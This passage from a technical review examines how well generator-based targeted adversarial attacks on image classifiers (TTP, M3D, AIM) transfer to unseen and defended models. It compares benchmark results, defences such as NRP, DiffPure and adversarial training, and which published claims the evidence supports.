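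The paper's formula counts any wrong label as a success, but the targeted scores evidently count only predictions of the target class. Several targeted attacks score 0.0% on ViT, which would be almost impossible if ViT's ordinary mistakes counted.

| Victim | TTP | M3D | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 88.5% | 69.4% |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 89.2% | 51.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 52.4% | 79.8% | 43.3% |
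| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | 47.8% | 76.4% | 40.4% |
| Swin | 30.5% | 60.5% | 24.6% |
| PiT | 12.6% | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| ViT | 8.0% | 32.5% | 12.2% |

Over the seven victims other than ResNet-50, TTP averages 36.6%, M3D 61.9% and AIM 28.7%. TTP's 79.7% average in the 2021 test therefore depended heavily on the choice of victims, since three of the four were ResNets or a DenseNet, which resemble ResNet-50.

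TTP does better on Visformer than on Inception-v3, which is purely convolutional, and its results on Swin come close to those on Inception-v3. Whether a victim is a convolutional network or a transformer therefore does not fully predict how well TTP does on it. Skip connections do not predict the victims' order either, since MobileNet-v2 has them and VGG-16 does not.

The order resembles the one for untargeted attacks. The basic untargeted attack with momentum also does best on VGG-16 (57.9%), then on MobileNet-v2 (53.4%) and Inception-v3 (37.4%), and worst on PiT (22.5%) and ViT (14.5%). Only Visformer changes places, ranking fifth of the seven victims for that attack and third for TTP. TTP's low score on ViT may reflect how hard ViT is to fool from a ResNet-50 in general, as well as anything specific to targeted transfer.

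M3D beats TTP by 17 points on VGG-16 and by 23 to 30 points on each of the other six networks. Its two surrogates share one architecture, so the gain from making them disagree is not limited to networks with that architecture.

AIM does surprisingly poorly in the benchmark, where it trails TTP on every victim except ViT and PiT and leads on PiT by only 0.2 points. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it beat TTP by more than 20 points on convolutional networks and by about 15 or more on transformers. Its benchmark lead on ViT, 12.2% to 8.0%, is probably real, since sampling 1,000 images would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. The guiding images could account for part of AIM's poor result, because the choice of image changed its success rate by more than ten points in Li and colleagues' experiments.

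### The low score on ResNet-50

TTP's 71.1% on ResNet-50 is puzzlingly low, because this is presumably the network its generators were trained to fool. In the 2021 test, TTP reached 97.02% on its ResNet50 surrogate. M3D dropped less, from 98.33% to 88.5%. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 3 points in either direction, which is too small to explain either drop.

The best guess is that the two networks have the same architecture but different weights. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, the library that supplies these classifiers, has updated its ResNets with stronger data augmentation, which makes them more robust. They recommend loading the updated weights with the setting "DEFAULT". PyTorch's documentation lists ResNet-50 weights with a name ending in "V2". TTP's released training code dates from July 2021, and Zhao and colleagues' instructions for M3D install torchvision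 0.8.2. Both are older than the updated weights. If Wang and colleagues tested the released generators on an updated ResNet-50, that network was an unseen victim.

Several results fit this guess:

- The scores look like transfer to a close relative. In the 2021 test, TTP reached 80.56% from ResNet50 to ResNet152, and M3D reached 93.85%.
- TTP's result on VGG-16 changed much less, from 78.8% in 2021 to 71.8% in the benchmark. The updates that Wang and colleagues describe concern the ResNets.
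- Four untargeted attacks in the benchmark, MTA, DSM, AGS and QAA, use surrogates that their developers trained. They score between 68.7% and 82.5% on ResNet-50 and do better on VGG-16, as TTP and M3D also do by a small margin. Most attacks computed directly on the benchmark's ResNet-50 score above 94% on it.

The logit attack of Zhao, Liu and Larson, run for 300 steps, scores only 57.2% on ResNet-50. Outdated weights cannot explain this low score if Wang and colleagues ran the attack on the same ResNet-50 that they tested, because the attack needs no trained generator. Something else in the benchmark's settings may lower scores on the surrogate.

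A difference in target classes is a less likely explanation. Each of the 1,000 images comes with its own target label, and covering all these labels could require hundreds of single-target generators. Wang and colleagues do not state which classes they used instead. Naseer and colleagues have released generators for the usual ten classes, plus 90 more for ResNet50 only. Zhao and colleagues have released M3D generators for the same ten. If the benchmark used those ten, its targets are the same as those used for the 97.02% result.

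Saving the images probably explains even less. Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary files before testing them. Rounding a pixel to a whole number changes it by at most half a level, which is small compared with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Saving as JPG would also discard some detail, however.

The weights explanation is easy to test. An experimenter could perturb the 1,000 images with the released ResNet50 generators and classify them using ResNet-50 with the old weights and then with the updated ones. If success returned to about 97% with the old weights, the change in weights would explain the 71.1% result. Until someone runs this test, that result is weak evidence that TTP fails on its own surrogate.

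### Google Cloud Vision

Success rates in the Google Cloud Vision test described earlier varied widely between target classes. Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 perturbed images for each class and method, and counted an image as a success if the ten labels returned included an accepted one.

| Target class | TTP | M3D | Accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 26% | 47% | "Street sign" or "signage" |
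| Bulldog | 25% | 61% | "Dog" or "companion dog" |
| Goose | 4% | 37% | "Goose" or "geese" |
| Parachute | 4% | 23% | "Parachute" only |
| Grey owl | 0% | 24% | "Owl" or either of two owl species |

TTP's two best results are for the targets with the broadest accepted labels. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the 100 images were a random sample of the validation set, about 12 of them showed a dog before perturbation. Some of the labels counted in TTP's 25% for "bulldog" could therefore be correct for the original photographs. M3D's 61% could also include such labels, but they would make up a much smaller share of it.

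TTP hardly worked on the other three targets. One of them, parachute, reached 89.8% from ResNet50 to VGG16, so a high success rate on another ImageNet classifier evidently does not guarantee success on a system with different labels and training data. Some targeted transfer to such a system is possible, since M3D reached 23% to 37% on the same three targets.

### Comparison with iterative attacks

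The per-image attacks in the 2021 comparison were weak by later standards. The strongest of them reached 19.43% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 in the main test. The 300-step logit attack described earlier reached 72.5% between the same architectures, though in a different test. Naseer and colleagues argue that optimising a single image inherently cannot capture the global patterns that a generator learns, but the benchmark results give little support to this claim. L2T, a per-image attack that learns how to transform the image as it runs, reached 80.5% on VGG-16, 79.4% on Inception-v3, 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. It beat TTP on all seven unseen victims and M3D on all but VGG-16. Everywhere Attack, which plants the target in many regions of the image, beat TTP on all but VGG-16. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories of attack may mislead. Here, the per-image attacks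 ran directly on the benchmark's ResNet-50, while the generators may have learned from an older one, and the two groups probably had different target classes. The scores are still enough to reject the impression from the 2021 tables that per-image attacks are far behind.

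## Transfer to defended models

Researchers also test transfer attacks on "defended models", but the term covers models protected in three different ways. A defender can clean the image before the classifier receives it, train the classifier on altered photographs, or train it on adversarial examples. TTP's success rate ranges from over 80% to almost zero across these defences.

### Cleaning the image

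JPEG compression and median blur are the simplest ways to clean an input image. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the square around it, which removes extreme values that a perturbation has introduced but also removes thin details of the image itself, such as a cat's whisker. Naseer and colleagues tested JPEG at 50% quality, median blur with a 5×5 square, and a form of JPEG redesigned for neural networks.

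Other cleaners are neural networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe several in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, which compares 23 attacks and 11 defences. HGD is a denoiser trained so that a classifier's intermediate features for the cleaned image match those for the original photograph. DiffPure gradually adds random noise to the image to help mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.

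NRP, the neural representation purifier, comes from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020), which shares its lead author with TTP. Each training step has two parts:

1. An attack adds random noise to a photograph, then changes the pixels within a budget so that the features in a fixed VGG network move as far as possible from those of the original.
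2. The purifier receives the perturbed image and learns to undo the damage. Its loss combines the remaining difference in features, the difference in pixels and a term from a critic network that learns to tell cleaned images from originals.

The purifier's training used 25,000 photographs and no class labels. The purifier outputs an ordinary image, so a defender can place it in front of any classifier without retraining either network.

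Cleaning also damages images that nobody has attacked. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as measured by Naseer and colleagues.

| Classifier | No cleaning | JPEG | Median blur | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.24% | 67.34% | 53.86% | 72.00% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.65% | 68.92% | 61.27% | 72.01% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 70.82% | 61.30% | 73.21% |

Median blur lowers VGG19's accuracy by about 20 points, a loss few operators would accept permanently. NRP lowers the accuracy of each of the three classifiers by less than 3 points.

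### Training on altered photographs

AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training photograph, which makes a classifier more robust to natural corruptions such as noise and blur. Stylised training uses photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes texture a poor predictor of the class, so the classifier has to rely more on shape. Neither method involves adversarial perturbations, so any protection against them is a side effect.

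ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 76.15%. AugMix raised it to 77.53%, while training on stylised images alone lowered it to 60.18% and training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images lowered it to 74.59%.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ) over photographs x with true labels y. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

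max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all perturbations δ within the budget.

At each step, the trainer attacks the current network, then updates its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. The attack can only approximate the maximum loss.

The adversarially trained victim models in the TTP paper come from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who released them with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. They trained ResNet50s with perturbation budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attack used in training took three steps per batch, so each weight update needed about four gradient computations instead of one. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.80% without adversarial training to 73.73% at a budget of 0.5, 72.05% at 1 and 54.53% at 8.

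Naseer and colleagues tested TTP on the two networks trained with the smallest budgets. The accuracies they report for these networks, 73.73% and 72.05%, match those of the networks that Salman and colleagues trained with budgets of 0.5 and 1. TTP's usual budget of 16 is therefore 32 times the largest perturbation used to train the first network and 16 times the largest used to train the second.

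Randomised smoothing, which appears in the 2026 benchmark, also changes how the classifier makes predictions. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The classifier normally trains on noisy images too, because it would otherwise classify the noisy copies less accurately.

### TTP's results in 2021

All the victims in the next table are ResNet50s, like the single surrogate, so they differ from it mainly in training. The last four columns give TTP's target success rates for generators trained against ResNet50 alone or against four ResNets.

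| Victim's training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | One surrogate, ε = 16 | Four surrogates, ε = 16 | One surrogate, ε = 32 | Four surrogates, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.53% | 73.09% | 88.79% | 78.66% | 89.96% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 74.59% | 87.40% | 92.96% | 91.27% | 94.15% |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 30.17% | 57.75% | 41.52% | 70.70% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.1 | 74.78% | 45.40% | 74.95% | 75.97% | 90.42% |
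| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.5 | 73.16% | 1.99% | 7.62% | 30.94% | 58.25% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 73.73% | 4.63% | 14.23% | 46.82% | 70.22% |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 72.05% | 0.56% | 1.24% | 16.35% | 34.21% |

An L2 budget limits the length of the perturbation, measured here with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard image changes each value by about 0.3 levels out of 255, and one of length 0.1 changes each by less than 0.1 levels.

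AugMix offers little protection. TTP scores 73.09% against it, only about 5 points below its result on an undefended WideResNet-50-2. A model trained on both stylised and ordinary images is even easier to attack. A ResNet50 trained only on stylised images is much more resistant, but part of that resistance may come from its low accuracy.

Low accuracy cannot explain the results for adversarial training. The victim trained with a budget of 1 is 12 points more accurate than the stylised one, yet TTP reaches its target on only 0.56% of images. That rate is above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to be useful to an attacker.

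Training against a change of 1 protects against a change of 16, probably because adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, at least those that a change of 1 can reverse. Training a generator against an ordinary ResNet50 does not discourage it from using such features, so much of its pattern may have no effect on the defended model, however large the budget. The TTP experiments do not test this explanation directly.

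### Is a budget of 32 still small?

Doubling the perturbation budget adds only a few points on AugMix, as it does on ordinary victims. On the adversarially trained victims, it raises single-surrogate success about tenfold for the network trained with a budget of 0.5, from 4.63% to 46.82%, and almost thirtyfold for the one trained with a budget of 1, from 0.56% to 16.35%. With four surrogates, TTP reaches 34.21% on the latter network. Some of TTP's pattern must therefore affect adversarially trained classifiers when the perturbation is strong enough. Coarse shapes, such as a snowmobile's blades, are plausible candidates.

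A budget of 32 lets each pixel vary over a range that covers a quarter of the scale. Naseer and colleagues treat this budget as standard practice, and earlier work on generators had used it, but TTP's perturbations are already conspicuous at 16. At that limit, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.8 decibels for TTP. This corresponds to a typical change of about 13 levels per pixel, so TTP uses most of its budget almost everywhere in the image. The typical change for PGD under the same limit is about 10 levels.

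Ten graduate students also compared 3,000 pairs of perturbed images at ε = 16. They rated the images from generators lowest in visual quality of all the attack categories. The perturbation would be even easier to notice at ε = 32, so the results at that setting concern changes that a person would see. They remain relevant where no person looks at the image, for instance if an attacker only needs to get past an automatic filter.

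The 34.21% is also weak evidence about stronger adversarial training, because Naseer and colleagues did not test the networks trained with budgets of 2, 4 or 8. Single-surrogate success at ε = 32 fell by about two thirds between training budgets of 0.5 and 1, so it would probably be much lower at 8. Training with a budget of 8 would also reduce the defended model's accuracy by about 21 points.

### The defended models in the 2026 benchmark

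Wang and colleagues also tested TTP and M3D on five defended models at ε = 16. The table adds TTP results from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success. They used 5,000 photographs that several ordinary classifiers all label correctly. The last column shows how often the defended model mislabelled these photographs without an attack.

| Defence | TTP, target class | M3D, target class | TTP, any wrong label | No attack, wrong label |
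|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 57.8% | 80.2% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| NRP | 1.8% | 3.5% | 36.2% | 9.8% |
| DiffPure | 1.5% | 1.7% | 37.4% | 8.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.3% | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 25.3% | 22.2% |

The HGD denoiser provides little protection. TTP succeeds more often against it than against the undefended MobileNet-v2 or Swin, although the classifier behind the denoiser also affects this comparison. On the adversarially trained model, the 0.2% success rate is two images out of 1,000, which is no better than guessing. M3D's large lead on undefended models also disappears there, consistent with its 0.85% success rate on the ResNet50 adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 1.

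The failure extends beyond generators. Nearly every other targeted attack in the benchmark scores at most 0.3% against both adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The exception is OPS, originally an untargeted attack, which scores 45.2% and 36.3%. These scores are suspicious because OPS reaches the target class on only 19.7% of images against an undefended VGG-16. The scores for defended models may count any wrong label as a success.

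The columns for wrong labels show that a defended model can still misclassify an image when the attack misses its target class. With DiffPure, TTP raised the error rate from 8.3% to 37.4%. If the two sets of tests are comparable, DiffPure leaves enough of the perturbation to cause errors but rarely enough to produce the target class. Adversarial training does better, since TTP added only about 3 percentage points to an error rate that was already high.

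That last result depends on how the victim was trained. The adversarially trained network in the table used a budget of 8. Another, trained with an L2 budget of 3, mislabelled 68.7% of TTP's images and 23.0% of the clean ones. PubDef, a classifier trained on adversarial examples made with 24 public models, mislabelled 90.0% of TTP's images, but it was designed for a budget of 4. So "adversarially trained" is hard to interpret without the type and size of the training budget.

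### Did TTP break NRP?

In the 2021 TTP paper, Naseer and colleagues describe input-processing defences, including NRP, as "broken", but a score of 1.8% in the benchmark seems to contradict this. Much of the conflict comes from the perturbation budget. The benchmark used only ε = 16, where both papers find NRP comparatively effective. Naseer and colleagues write that NRP resists better than JPEG and median blur up to that budget, then quickly breaks as the perturbation grows. At ε = 32, median blur resisted best.

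The 2021 results are charted without exact figures, so it is unclear how much disagreement remains at 16. The victim models also differed. Naseer and colleagues placed NRP in front of VGG19 and DenseNet121, while Wang and colleagues do not name the classifier behind it. The purifier's version may matter too, since the original paper describes a network built from dense blocks, whereas Zhao, Zhang and colleagues list a ResNet with 1.2 million parameters.

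NRP was very effective against CDA, TTP's predecessor. In the 2020 paper, CDA at ε = 16 reduced an Inception-ResNet's accuracy from 97.8% to 30.9%, and NRP restored it to 96.0%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that only 3.9% of CDA's images and 2.0% of GAP's still caused an error after NRP. They suggest that NRP works well on generators because it was trained on similar smooth, large-scale patterns, which DiffPure's fine-grained noise cannot remove. CDA's error rate of 62.0% after DiffPure fits this explanation, but TTP's error rates are almost the same after NRP (36.2%) and DiffPure (37.4%), which it does not explain.

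TTP is therefore harder for NRP to clean than CDA or GAP, but it does not break the defence at ε = 16. Naseer and colleagues have released the generators and code for testing them against NRP, so it would be easy to test the defence further. An experimenter could run the generators at ε = 16, 24 and 32 with the same purifier and classifier, and count target labels and other errors separately.

### Which claims the evidence supports

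Naseer and colleagues claim state-of-the-art targeted transfer against stylised models, adversarially trained models and input processing. The claim holds relative to GAP and CDA, since TTP beat both on every specially trained victim and, according to the paper, against every input-processing defence tested. However, TTP's success rate was only 4.63% on the victim trained at a budget of 0.5, so it failed on about 19 images out of 20 despite more than doubling CDA's 2.10%.

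At ε = 16, the evidence supports TTP's effectiveness only against classifiers trained for robustness to corruption or style, and against weak denoisers such as HGD. The published successes against adversarially trained networks used either a larger budget of ε = 32 or networks trained against extremely small perturbations.

These failures may partly reflect the choice of surrogate, because the TTP generators in these tests were trained only against ordinarily trained networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also test RFA, a per-image attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate. RFA made the adversarially trained model in the table above mislabel 62.0% of images, compared with 25.3% for TTP. A budget of 16 is therefore enough for an untargeted attack to fool such a model on most images. Training a TTP generator against an adversarially trained surrogate would show whether a targeted attack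 can do the same.
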